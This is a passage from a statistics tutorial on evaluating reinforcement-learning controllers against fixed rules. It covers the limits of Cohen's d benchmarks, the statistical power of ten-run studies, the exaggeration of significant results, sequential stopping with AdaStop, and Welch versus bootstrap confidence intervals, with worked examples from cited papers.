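Many papers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen introduced these labels as a starting point for researchers planning studies of human behaviour, who have to guess the size of the effect before they can work out how many people to recruit. Cohen found that researchers considered this guess the hardest part.

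Cohen (1992) explains in *A Power Primer* that he chose the medium value to represent an effect "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful ...". He set the small value to be noticeably smaller but not trivial, and the large value to be as far above medium as small was below it. He says he set these definitions subjectively. Later surveys gave the medium value some support, since they found it was close to the average effect in various fields.

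Lakens calls the benchmarks arbitrary and, citing Cohen's 1988 book, says the only reason to use them is that a finding is too new to compare with the literature. He adds that a treatment that reliably reduced suicides with a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal.

The labels describe the gap poorly even in the invented data. The learned policy's advantage is "large" by Cohen's d (0.82) but just below "large" by Hedges' g (0.79), and the interval for d covers all three labels.

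Cohen's benchmarks are even less suitable for simulators, because the experimenter's choices affect the SD. Cohen's example of a medium effect is 7.5 IQ points, half of the population SD of 15. That SD describes how much people differ, and a psychologist can't change it by recruiting more of them. In a simulator, the experimenter decides how random the traffic is, how long an episode lasts and how many episodes go into each score, all of which change the SD. In addition, the surveys used to support the "medium" benchmark covered behavioural research, and nothing suggests that half an SD is typical for controllers.

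Even comparisons between learning algorithms often give larger values. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) trained two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on a simulated running robot and found a d of 0.93 in favour of SAC. Even with that many runs, the 95% interval is about 0.7 to 1.1. The value of d doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on the spread, although they describe this "relative effect size" as "independent of the spread of the considered distributions". If the SD halves and the gap stays the same, d doubles.

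### Testing for longer raises d

Suppose the learned policy's true average is 4 points above the rule's, single episodes have an SD of 20, and each run's score is the average of m episodes. If both arms have the same training SD (σ_train) and episode SD (σ_episode), the true value of d is

$$d = \frac{4}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{episode}}^2/m}}$$

The experimenter chooses m. The table shows d for several choices, all with the same two controllers and the same gap of 4 points.

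| Episodes per run | d with no training variation | d with a training SD of 4 in both arms | d with a training SD of 4 in the learned arm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The second column applies when the researcher trains one policy and tests it repeatedly. As testing gets longer, d rises from "small" to 20 and has no upper limit. In the third column both arms vary between training runs, as when a researcher compares two learning methods or retunes the rule for every run. Longer testing doesn't reduce that variation, so d can't pass 4/4 = 1. The last column covers the common case of a learned method against a fixed rule. The pooled variance is the average of the learned arm's training variance and the rule's, which is zero, so d can't pass 4/√8 = 1.41.

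Glass's Δ, in the last column, has no such limit because it divides by the rule's SD alone, which keeps shrinking as the number of episodes per run grows. At 10,000 episodes per run, Δ is 20.

Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) corrected the same problem in their own results in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*. They simulated tutoring software with 10,000 learners, 50 times over, to test a change that helps a group of about 2,000 learners whom the software underrates. Their first submission reported a d of 42.98 because they calculated it from the 50 group averages, and an average over 2,000 learners varies very little between repeats. Calculated from individual learners, d is 0.83. In both calculations, the raw difference is 0.088 on an ability scale from 0 to 1.

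Both values are calculated correctly. The d of 0.83 measures the gap relative to the differences between learners, which is what a teacher would care about, while the d of 42.98 mostly reflects the size of the simulated class. A paper that reports d for controllers should therefore state what one score is, for example "the average of 100 test episodes of one trained policy".

### Values of 5, 60 and 66

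Very large values of d appear regularly in papers on learned control. *Smart Traffic Signals* (Mahato, 2025) compares learned traffic lights with a fixed timetable in a simulated network of four intersections, with 20 ten-minute runs for each controller. It reports a d of 4.73 for the number of vehicles that got through and −66.13 for waiting time (negative because less waiting is better).

The d of 4.73 comes from 1,153.15 vehicles per run against 1,146.40, an increase of 6.75 vehicles or 0.59%. Mahato published all 40 scores, and the pooled SD works out at 1.4 vehicles. The SD is so small because a vehicle enters the simulator every half second, which makes about 1,200 in ten minutes, and the only thing that varies between runs is which of eight entry points each vehicle uses. Nearly all the vehicles get through under either controller. Mahato reads the 4.73 as a sign of "a meaningful impact",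 but his interval for the raw difference, 5.9 to 7.6 vehicles, is much more informative.

The SD in this study doesn't include variation from training, because vehicle entry is the only source of randomness. Both values of d therefore describe one set of trained controllers on one road layout.

The waiting times differ by far more in practical terms, at 1,145 seconds against 5,264. Mahato calls these averages in some places and cumulative waits in others, but they must be totals, because nobody can wait 5,264 seconds in a ten-minute simulation. The wait per vehicle falls from about 4.6 seconds to about 1.0, a 78% reduction that saves under four seconds. Neither figure can be read from a d of −66. The value of d also depends heavily on which SD is used, because the timetable's is 84 seconds and the learned controller's is 26. Dividing the difference by the first gives 49 and dividing it by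 the second gives 156.

*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba, 2026) shows that ranking gaps by d can give a very different order from ranking them by size. The study simulated a base station that divides its transmission power among three users, with ten seeds per method. Each seed's score is an average over 2,000 time steps. The best learned method, a neural bandit, predicts the immediate reward of each power setting. One simple rule gives every user a constant 2 watts, and another, water-filling, gives more power to users with better channels.

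| Comparison | Raw gap (bits per channel use) | d |
|---|---|---|
| Neural bandit over constant power | 0.94 | 60.0 |
| Constant power over DQN | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Neural bandit over water-filling | 0.29 | 16.5 |

The smallest gap in the table has a d about 30 times that of the gap just above it. The difference comes from DQN's training, in which ten seeds scored from 0.62 to 3.70, with an SD of 0.94. The other three methods have SDs below 0.02. The d of 0.52 is a useful warning that DQN is unreliable, but a misleading measure of how much better the rule is.

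A more ordinary example is *Spatiotemporal Decision Transformer for Traffic Coordination* (2026), which reports d values of 2.01 to 2.84 over the best rival method on four road networks. The improvements are about 5 to 6%, and both methods' scores vary by 2 to 2.5% of their means, so we would expect a d of 2 to 3. The paper concludes that the gains are practically meaningful because every d exceeds 0.8. A 5% improvement may well be worth having, but that depends on what the system costs to install and maintain, which d doesn't measure.

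### When the rule never varies

A deterministic rule gets the same score in every run if the scenario doesn't change, so its SD is zero. Glass's version of d is then undefined, because it divides by that SD.

A researcher can still compute Cohen's d by entering zero as the rule's SD, but pooling then halves the learned policy's variance, which makes d 41% larger than it would be with the learned policy's SD alone. In *LightSim*, the fixed timetable has a single score, and the DQN policies beat it by 8.71 points with a spread of ± 0.79. If the 0.79 is an SD, d is 11.0 with the learned policy's SD and 15.6 with the pooled one. It makes more sense to report the gap and the learned policy's spread, and to leave d out.

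A rule can also have a tiny SD instead of a zero one, which is worse in practice because the software raises no error.

### Is d worth reporting?

Lakens argues for d because it puts results from different scales on a common one, lets later researchers combine studies, and helps them plan new ones. The planning argument is sound, since a test's chance of detecting a gap depends on the size of that gap relative to the SD. A researcher deciding how many runs to do therefore needs either d or both the gap and the SD. A d from an earlier study applies only if the new study uses the same number of episodes per run and the same kind of scenarios. Lakens also points out that a sample size based on an uncertain d is very uncertain.

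Combining values of d across studies is harder to defend for controllers. Suppose two laboratories test the same pair of controllers, with a true gap of 4 points, an episode SD of 20 and no training variation. One averages 10 episodes per run and the other 100, so their values of d are around 0.63 and 2.0. In a meta-analysis of d, the laboratories would appear to disagree, although both measured the same gap. A percentage change from the rule's score is often a better common scale. It works for delay, energy or vehicle counts, where zero means none, but not for rewards such as those in *LightSim*, where whoever wrote the reward function chose the zero point.

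Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020) argue in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* that researchers should decide whether to report a standardised difference, and which version suits the study, rather than report one out of habit.

For most comparisons between a learned policy and a rule, the raw difference should come first. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, the learned controller saved each vehicle 14.3 seconds compared with the actuated rule. A traffic engineer can weigh that saving against the cost of the equipment. Because the spread across seeds was below 0.5% of each mean, d would be above 80, but knowing this would not help the engineer make that comparison.

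Raw differences are less helpful when the score is an arbitrary reward, but a second rule can provide a scale. In the traffic study, replacing the fixed timetable with the actuated rule saved 9.2 seconds, and the learned controller's further gain over the actuated rule was about one and a half times that. Gains in reward points can be compared the same way. If a paper also reports both SDs, the number of runs and the number of episodes per run, readers can calculate the pooled and Glass versions of d. The paired version also requires the SD of the differences.

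### The chance that a learned run beats a rule run

The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly chosen run of the learned policy scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the rule. Lakens considers it easier to understand than d. Comparing each of the ten learned scores with each of the ten rule scores gives 100 pairs, of which the learned policy wins 71, loses 24 and ties 5. Counting each tie as half a win gives an estimate of 0.735.

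If both sets of scores follow normal curves with similar SDs, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the learned policy beats one of the simple rule is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. For a d of 0.82, this is 0.72. Converting the ends of the interval for d gives about 0.47 to 0.89, so the learned policy might win slightly less than half the time or nearly nine times in ten. This range reflects the same uncertainty as the interval for d but is easier to interpret.

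The 0.735 applies to two runs under different scenarios. When both controllers faced the same scenario, the learned policy won all ten times.

Iradukunda and colleagues report a related measure, Cliff's delta, which is the share of pairs won minus the share lost. For the invented data it is 0.71 − 0.24 = 0.47. They label values from 0.33 up to 0.474 "medium", so the gap is "medium" by Cliff's delta but "large" by Cohen's d.

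The probability that a run of the learned policy outscores a run of the rule doesn't depend on the units, and one extreme score can't distort it much. But like Cohen's d, it changes with the number of episodes per run. With a gap of 4, an episode SD of 20 and no training variation, it is 0.56 for one episode per run, 0.92 for 100 and practically 1 for 10,000. With a training SD of 4 in both arms, it can't exceed 0.76, however many episodes each run has.

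The probability that a run of one method beats a run of the other also stops changing once the two groups no longer overlap. In the wireless study, every seed of the neural bandit beat every seed of the constant-power rule and every seed of DQN, so both comparisons have a probability of 1, even though the raw gaps were 0.94 and 1.29.

For a control engineer, the most serious weakness of the probability of superiority is that it treats a narrow loss and a disastrous one the same. The method from the previous section that collapses in 5% of training runs has a slightly lower true mean than the rule, yet a random run of it beats a random run of the rule about 68% of the time.

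## How large a gap can ten runs detect?

In the invented data, the learned policy scored 4 points more than the rule (d = 0.82), but the interval for d ran from about −0.1 to 1.7. The policy may be no better than the rule, or it may be better and ten runs were too few to show it. To decide between these, we need to know how large a gap ten runs can detect.

### The threshold at ten runs

A significance test starts by supposing that the two methods have the same true mean. Under that assumption, the p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a gap significant when the p-value is below 5%. The usual test for two independent groups is the t-test, which divides the raw difference by its standard error. With n runs per arm (each group in a comparison is an arm), that gives

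$$t = \frac{\text{raw difference}}{s_{\text{pooled}}\sqrt{2/n}} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

With ten runs per arm, the pooled SD has 18 degrees of freedom, and a two-sided test at the 5% level needs a t beyond 2.101 in either direction. The smallest significant d is therefore

$$d = 2.101 \times \sqrt{0.2} = 0.94$$

A gap of 0.8 SDs, which Cohen would call large, is not significant with ten runs per arm. The smallest significant gap is 2.27 SDs with three runs per arm, 1.46 with five, 0.64 with twenty and 0.28 with a hundred.

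In the invented data, 0.94 pooled SDs is 4.6 points. The observed 4 points give t = 1.84 and p = 0.08, so this test doesn't find a significant difference. (It treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. Matching the scores run by run is a different and much more sensitive analysis.)

### Power

The 0.94 threshold applies to the observed gap, which varies from study to study. If the true d were exactly 0.94, the observed gap would fall below the threshold in about half of all studies with ten runs per arm, and the test would miss the difference. Power is the chance that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Here, power is the share of the noncentral t distribution, centred near d√5, that lies beyond ±2.101.

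| True d | Power with ten runs per arm | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 394 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 26 |
| 1.0 | 56% | 17 |
| 1.32 | 80% | 10 |
| 2.0 | 99% | 6 |

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means a study would miss a true difference one time in five. Ten runs per arm reach 80% power only if the true gap is at least 1.32 SDs. If the invented policy's true advantage were the observed 0.82 SDs, ten runs per arm would detect it about 41% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 25 runs per arm.

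Many studies use far fewer than ten runs. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) looked at the deep reinforcement learning papers from one large conference in 2022. Of the 18 papers that used a popular set of simulated robot tasks, 11 had three to five runs per method and only three had more than ten.

Colas and colleagues checked power by simulation in their 2019 guide. With ten normally distributed scores per arm, Welch's t-test detected a d of 0.5 in 18.6% of trials and a d of 1.0 in 55.3%, which agrees with the table above. The guide's main text gives higher run counts than 64 and 17, about 100 for a d of 0.5 and 20 for a d of 1.0, because Colas and colleagues tested only certain sample sizes. For a d of 0.5, 50 runs gave 69% power and 100 gave 94%, and they tested no sizes in between.

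For real algorithms, according to the guide's main text, 10 to 15 runs are enough for tests of means to separate SAC from TD3, where d was 0.93. The supporting table gives Welch's test 79% power at ten runs, but another table based on the same two sets of scores gives 59% for a larger d of 1.0. The column headings in the supporting table are probably swapped, because the columns for the two t-tests show zero power at two runs, which in every other table happens only with rank-based tests. If the headings are swapped, Welch's test had 64% power at ten runs and 78% at fifteen.

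### Choosing the number of runs

The necessary number of runs depends on the SD of single runs, σ, and the smallest true gap worth detecting, Δ. The difference between two means of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant, the observed difference must lie about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 SDs below its centre. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

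$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

This version assumes that the experimenter knows σ. Having to estimate it adds about one run per arm.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the formula to training language models, where scores had an SD of about 5 points across seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99. Halving the gap quadruples the number of seeds needed. Verma notes that many published gains are about 2 points and that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds. The same seed counts apply to controllers with the same ratio of gap to SD.

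Reducing σ also increases power. In one of Verma's comparisons, a low-precision version of the model had about a third of the SD of the standard version, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7. For a controller, the easiest way to reduce σ is usually to test each trained policy on more episodes, until most of the remaining variance comes from training. Verma also warns against using the SD between checkpoints of one training run in the formula, because it doesn't indicate how many seeds a comparison needs.

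Researchers normally estimate σ from a pilot study. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, suggests a pilot of about ten seeds for a paired comparison and sets Δ to the smallest improvement the researcher would care about. This is better than using the gap observed in the pilot, which is very uncertain.

Even so, a pilot of ten runs gives only a rough estimate of how many runs are needed. Suppose a city treats the invented data as a pilot and decides a gain of 2 points would be worth having. With the pooled SD of 4.86, the formula gives about 93 runs per arm. But the 95% interval for the true SD is 3.7 to 7.2, so the number needed could be anywhere from about 50 to 200 per arm.

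Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two variants of DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated running robot, starting with a pilot of five seeds each. The mean scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with SDs of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave p = 0.1, so the gap of 1,382 was not significant. They estimated that a test would miss a true gap of that size 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% with ten. Those figures are for a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-tailed test would miss the gap a little over 60% of the time with five seeds and about 30% with ten.

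With ten seeds each, the gap was 1,633 and p was 0.0037. The plan worked, but it relied on uncertain pilot estimates of the gap and the SDs. The pilot's gap was 1.17 SDs, with an interval from roughly −0.2 to 2.5, so a true gap of half an SD was possible and would have required 64 runs. The first variant had the larger SD in the pilot but the smaller one with ten seeds.

The same tutorial shows how a pilot that underestimates the SD leads to too few runs. If the true SD is 1, detecting a gap of 0.9 with 80% power in a one-tailed test takes 17 runs per arm. If the pilot suggests an SD of 0.6 for both algorithms, the calculation gives seven runs per arm, which would detect the gap a little less than half the time. For a single algorithm, a pilot of five runs produces an SD that low about one time in six. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main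 study than the calculation gives.

A researcher can also estimate power by resampling pilot scores. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) does this for a noisy environment where a five-seed test had found no significant difference between its method and four rivals. The simulation scaled each method's five scores to a common centre, drew new samples from them, multiplied the rival's draws by 1.5 and applied a rank-based test, repeating the process 4,000 times. A 1.5-fold gap produced a significant result 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. These figures may be optimistic, because resampling can't produce a rare failure that is absent from the original five scores.

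### Why significant results exaggerate

Low power also inflates the effects that reach significance. Suppose the true d is 0.5 and a hundred laboratories each compare the two methods with ten runs per arm. About 18 of them will find a significant difference in the right direction. Each must have observed a d of at least 0.94, almost twice the true value, because no smaller value is significant. On average they report a d of 1.24. Hedges' correction reduces this to 1.19, still about 2.4 times the true value.

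| True d | Average d in significant results that favour the better method | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.18 | 5.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.6 times |
| 1.0 | 1.39 | 1.4 times |
| 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.2 times |

Someone who reads only the significant results from ten-run studies will see an average d of about 1.2 to 1.4, whether the true effect is small or large.

Reporting the raw difference instead of d does not remove the exaggeration. If the true d is 0.5 and the SD is 5 points, the true gap is 2.5 points, but the average gap in significant studies is about 5.6 points, or 2.2 times as large. The exaggeration is slightly larger for d, because studies whose sample SD happens to be too low are more likely to reach significance, and a low SD also inflates d.

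The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this an error of magnitude, or Type M error. They also describe errors of sign, or Type S errors, in which a significant result points the wrong way. With ten runs per arm, sign errors make up less than 1% of significant results when the true d is 0.5, but about 12% when it is 0.2. Gelman and Carlin advise researchers to estimate both risks using a plausible effect size from outside the study, since the study's own estimate may be exaggerated.

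An exaggerated result can also mislead the next study. A second laboratory that trusted a published d of 1.24 would plan 12 runs per arm for 80% power. If the true d is 0.5, the new study's power would be about 22%, so it would probably fail to replicate a real difference.

Sign errors are much more common when researchers compare single runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* considers a published gain of 7.7 percentage points in the success rate of agents that operate a computer. In the paper's own experiments, success rates varied between training runs with an SD of about 30 points. At that SD, comparing one run per arm would make a true 7.7-point gain look like a loss 33 to 44% of the time, and a true 20-point gain 25 to 34% of the time. If the errors in the means are roughly normal, ten runs per arm would still give the wrong sign for a 7.7-point gain about 28% of the time. Separating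 two methods 18 points apart would take about 46 runs per arm.

### What twenty seeds showed that three did not

Fast simulators now make larger studies practical. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated robot tasks in which a policy has to earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. They estimate that running the simulation on a graphics processor cut the time for their full set of experiments from most of a year to two weeks. They used the extra speed to train eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight tasks, and measured how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added seeds.

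On average, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the algorithms' intervals overlapped for most of training, and the ranking was unclear. Beyond five seeds the interval shrank slowly, so Tomilin and colleagues chose ten as their standard.

With ten seeds, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 5% of the mean on two tasks where a simple round robot moves around an arena, and about 30% on the three hardest tasks. With equal SDs and ten runs per method, the smallest significant gap between two methods is 1.31 times the half-width of either method's interval (0.94 SDs against 0.72). The gap would therefore have to be roughly 7% of the mean to be significant on the easy tasks, and about 39% on the hard ones. These figures are rough because the published half-widths average over algorithms and over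 both reward and cost.

On two tasks, one with a robot arm and one with a robot pushing a block, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the later ones varied more. If the SD had stayed the same, the interval with 20 seeds would have been about a fifth as wide as with three. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some training runs failed to produce a useful policy.

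This weakens the argument that seeds beyond five aren't worth running. Going from five to ten runs narrows a confidence interval by about 42% if the SD stays the same. If it narrows less than that, the extra runs have probably revealed variation the first five missed, which is useful to know.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

With ten runs per arm, it is usually a mistake to treat a non-significant difference as evidence that two methods perform the same, as papers often do. The 95% interval for the true gap extends 0.94 pooled SDs on either side of the observed gap. Even if the two observed means were identical, the data would be compatible with a true advantage of up to 0.94 SDs for either method.

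For the invented scores, the unpaired interval runs from −0.6 to 8.6 points, which includes both zero and a gap twice as large as the observed one. It would therefore be accurate to report that there was no significant difference on that test, but not that the learned policy is no better than the rule.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* retracts an earlier draft's conclusion that training could not fix a problem with one difficult action. That conclusion rested on a training method that had scored 0 out of 14. When the experimenters repeated the training with five seeds, the success rates were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. The method worked on most seeds, but its results varied widely, and the earlier score came from a single run.

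Showing that two controllers are practically equal requires an equivalence test. The researcher first decides the largest gap that would not matter, such as 1 point or 2% of the rule's energy use. In the usual procedure, they then calculate a 90% interval for the gap and declare the controllers equivalent only if the whole interval lies within that margin. With ten runs per arm, the interval extends 0.78 SDs on either side of the observed gap, so no result could establish a margin smaller than that. If the two true means are identical, showing that they are within half an SD of each other with 80% power takes about 70 runs per arm. Showing equivalence takes at least as many runs as detecting a difference as large as the margin.

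### Adding runs after looking

A researcher who gets p = 0.08 after ten runs may be tempted to do ten more and test again. Extra runs are informative, but testing at the usual threshold each time raises the false positive rate. If the two methods are truly equal, testing at ten runs per arm and again at twenty gives a false positive about 8% of the time instead of 5%. With five tests, at ten, twenty, thirty, forty and fifty runs, the rate is about 14%. Someone who kept adding runs without limit would eventually get a significant result for any pair of methods. (Even a single planned test can mislead. Colas and colleagues' 2018 tutorial compares five runs of DDPG with five more runs of the same program and gets p = 0.031.)

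A simple solution is to decide in advance when to test and use a stricter threshold each time. With two tests, a 2.5% threshold for each keeps the overall false-positive rate below 5%. The same method gives a rough check on published results. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* ran a five-seed test, found nothing significant, and then ran a fifteen-seed test that gave p < 0.002 against each of the four rivals. Dividing 5% by eight, for two tests against each of four rivals, gives a threshold of about 0.006, so all four differences remain significant.

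Mathieu and colleagues' AdaStop is a more efficient version of the same idea. Before starting, the researcher fixes the number of runs in each batch and the maximum number of batches, for example six batches of five runs per method. After each batch, the program repeatedly shuffles the method labels among the scores and records the gaps that arise by chance. It stops if the real gap exceeds nearly all of these. The cut-offs for stopping divide the permitted 5% false positive rate among the planned looks, so the overall rate stays at 5%.

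To measure how many runs AdaStop saves, Mathieu and colleagues drew repeatedly from the published SAC and TD3 scores. With batches of four runs and a maximum of 20 per method, AdaStop detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 runs on average. Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. On the running robot, five runs per method were enough to separate SAC from PPO.

The 5% guarantee is exact only when testing whether both methods have the same distribution of scores. When testing whether their means are equal, it is an approximation that can fail in small samples. In one simulation, two methods had the same mean, but one had scores with two widely separated peaks, and the false positive rate reached 9.5%. When one method instead scored much higher than usual in 10% of its runs, the rate reached 20%. Mathieu and colleagues recommend setting the maximum to at least 30 runs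 per method, even if most comparisons will stop earlier.

When AdaStop reaches its maximum number of runs without a significant gap, it "accepts" that the methods are equal, as it did for SAC and PPO on a hopping robot after 30 runs each. This means only that the test detected no difference, and it could easily have missed a true gap of half an SD. When AdaStop stops early, the observed gap tends to overstate the true one, because the test stops when the observed gap is large. A researcher who needs an accurate estimate of the gap should therefore do more runs after the test has finished. Other sequential methods handle robot trials recorded only as success or failure.

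## Which confidence interval or test suits ten runs?

The t-test behind the thresholds in the previous section assumes that both controllers' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. Both assumptions may be wrong here, because training adds variation that a rule doesn't have and sometimes produces a policy that fails completely. Several other intervals and tests assume less, but experts disagree about which to trust with ten runs.

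Suppose for now that the two controllers in the invented data faced different scenarios, so the policy's run 1 is unrelated to the rule's run 1.

### Welch's interval for the difference

Welch's t-test (Welch, 1947) compares two means without assuming equal standard deviations, and the same calculation gives a confidence interval for their difference. The squared standard error of the mean is 27.33/10 = 2.73 for the learned policy and 20/10 = 2.00 for the rule. Because the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the standard error of the difference is √4.73 = 2.18 points.

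The multiplier for that standard error depends on the degrees of freedom, which Welch's method estimates from the data:

$$\nu = \frac{\left(s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1} + \dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}} = \frac{4.73^2}{\dfrac{2.73^2}{9} + \dfrac{2.00^2}{9}} = 17.6$$

At 17.6 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.105, so the interval is 4 ± 2.105 × 2.18, or −0.6 to 8.6 points. The observed difference is 4/2.18 = 1.84 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.08.

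The ordinary t-test gives almost the same answer here as Welch's test, with 18 degrees of freedom instead of 17.6. When both controllers have the same number of runs, the two tests have the same t statistic and differ only in their degrees of freedom. That difference is largest when the rule is deterministic, because its variance term is then zero. Welch's degrees of freedom fall to nine and the multiplier rises to 2.262. The ordinary test would still use 2.101, and its false positive rate would be about 6.5%.

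Welch's method matters more when the run counts differ, which they often should, because a run of the rule may take seconds while a run of the learned policy includes training it in full. If the experimenter had run the rule 1,000 times and found the same mean and SD, the standard error would be 1.66 with 9.1 degrees of freedom, and the interval would be 0.3 to 7.7 points, which excludes zero. The ordinary test would use a standard error of 1.42, because it pools the SDs and the rule's 1,000 scores would almost entirely determine the pooled value.

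*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses Welch's test to compare methods with ten runs each and one summary value per run. The paper justifies this choice by noting that the runs were independent between methods and that the variances were unequal in several environments.

### Why overlap is a poor test

Many readers compare two means by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap, but this method often disagrees with Welch's interval for the difference. The two methods agree in the invented data, where the 95% intervals (100.3 to 107.7 and 96.8 to 103.2) overlap and Welch's interval includes zero.

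With ten runs per arm and equal SDs, each 95% confidence interval extends 2.262 standard errors either side of its mean, so the two intervals separate only when the means are more than 4.52 standard errors apart. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap passes 2.101 × √2 = 2.97 standard errors, because the variances of independent means add. If we require that the two intervals not overlap, the gap must therefore exceed 1.43 SDs, about 50% more than the 0.94 SDs needed for a significant t-test.

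If the two methods are equal, checking whether their confidence intervals overlap gives a false positive only about 0.5% of the time, but the check misses many real differences. With a true gap of 1.32 SDs, which the t-test detects 80% of the time, the intervals would fail to overlap less than half the time. Patterson and colleagues call the check low-powered for this reason and recommend plotting an interval for the difference. That interval also shows how large the gap might be, which a p-value doesn't.

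Error bars of one standard error mislead in the opposite direction. They stop overlapping when the gap between the two means exceeds twice the standard error of a single mean, which happens about 17% of the time when the two methods are equal.

Whenever the intervals for two algorithms overlap, Agarwal and colleagues compute an interval for the difference between them. With five runs per game on 26 Atari games, their interval for the improvement in median score of DrQ(ε) over DER was 0.01 to 0.21, which excludes zero. For SPR over DrQ, it was −0.09 to 0.18, which includes zero.

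### Using 1.96 with ten runs

The multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 1.96 when the true SD is known. With ten runs the SD is itself an estimate, so the multiplier should be 2.262. An interval of ± 1.96 standard errors is then 13% too narrow and captures the true mean about 92% of the time instead of 95%. Its coverage falls to 88% with five runs, where the multiplier should be 2.776, and to 81% with three runs, where it should be 4.303.

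This mistake still appears in recent work. In *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained policies that steer tiny magnetic robots through simulated blood vessels. They made ten independent runs for each setting and drew 95% bands on their training curves as mean ± 1.96 SD/√n. The rest of their analysis is careful. They reduced each run to one number before comparing settings and explained why an interval suited their purpose better than an SD.

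The paper also checked its intervals against a bootstrap of the same ten runs and found close agreement. This check couldn't reveal that the intervals were too narrow, because the bootstrap interval is too narrow as well. Bands 15% wider would probably not change the main findings. The system trains a policy in under ten minutes, so extra runs would have taken little time.

### The percentile bootstrap

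The bootstrap replaces assumptions about the shape of the scores with resampling. For the mean of the learned policy's ten scores, it works like this:

1. Draw ten scores at random from the ten observed ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of the ten drawn scores.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 means as the ends of the interval.

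For the learned policy, the percentile bootstrap gives an interval of about 101 to 107, compared with 100.3 to 107.7 from the t formula. To compare two controllers, the program resamples each group separately and takes the percentiles of the differences.

The interval is too narrow at ten runs for reasons that *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) sets out. On normal data, the percentile method amounts to using 1.96 instead of the t multiplier and dividing by n instead of n − 1 when calculating the SD. At ten runs, the half-width is therefore about

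$$\frac{1.96 \times \sqrt{9/10}}{2.262} = 0.82$$

of the t interval's, or 18% narrower. It captures the true mean roughly 90% of the time. The method also makes a partial correction for skewness, which is no help with normal data and adds noise in small samples.

For the difference between two groups of ten, the percentile bootstrap interval is about 12% narrower than Welch's. On the invented data it runs from about 0.0 to 8.1. The lower end is so close to zero that whether the interval includes zero can depend on the random resamples, so two researchers with the same twenty scores could reach opposite conclusions. Welch's interval includes zero by a clear margin.

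The percentile bootstrap can be corrected in three ways. The program can draw nine scores per resample instead of ten, so that the standard deviation of the resampled means equals the usual standard error. It can also use more extreme percentiles. At ten runs, the 0.9th and 99.1st percentiles give an interval about as wide as the t interval. The bootstrap t is a more thorough correction. For each resample, the program subtracts the original mean from the resample's mean and divides by the resample's own standard error. It then uses the percentiles of these ratios in place of ±2.262.

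In the simulations in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, the bootstrap t did extremely well on normal data, even in very small samples. It was also the best of seven methods on strongly skewed data, although every method's intervals missed the true value too often on one side. On the skewed data, an ordinary t interval needed about 5,000 observations to bring its error rate on each side within 10% of the target, while the bootstrap t needed about 100. The percentile bootstrap was better than the t interval only with about 35 observations or more, so skewness is no reason to prefer it at ten runs.

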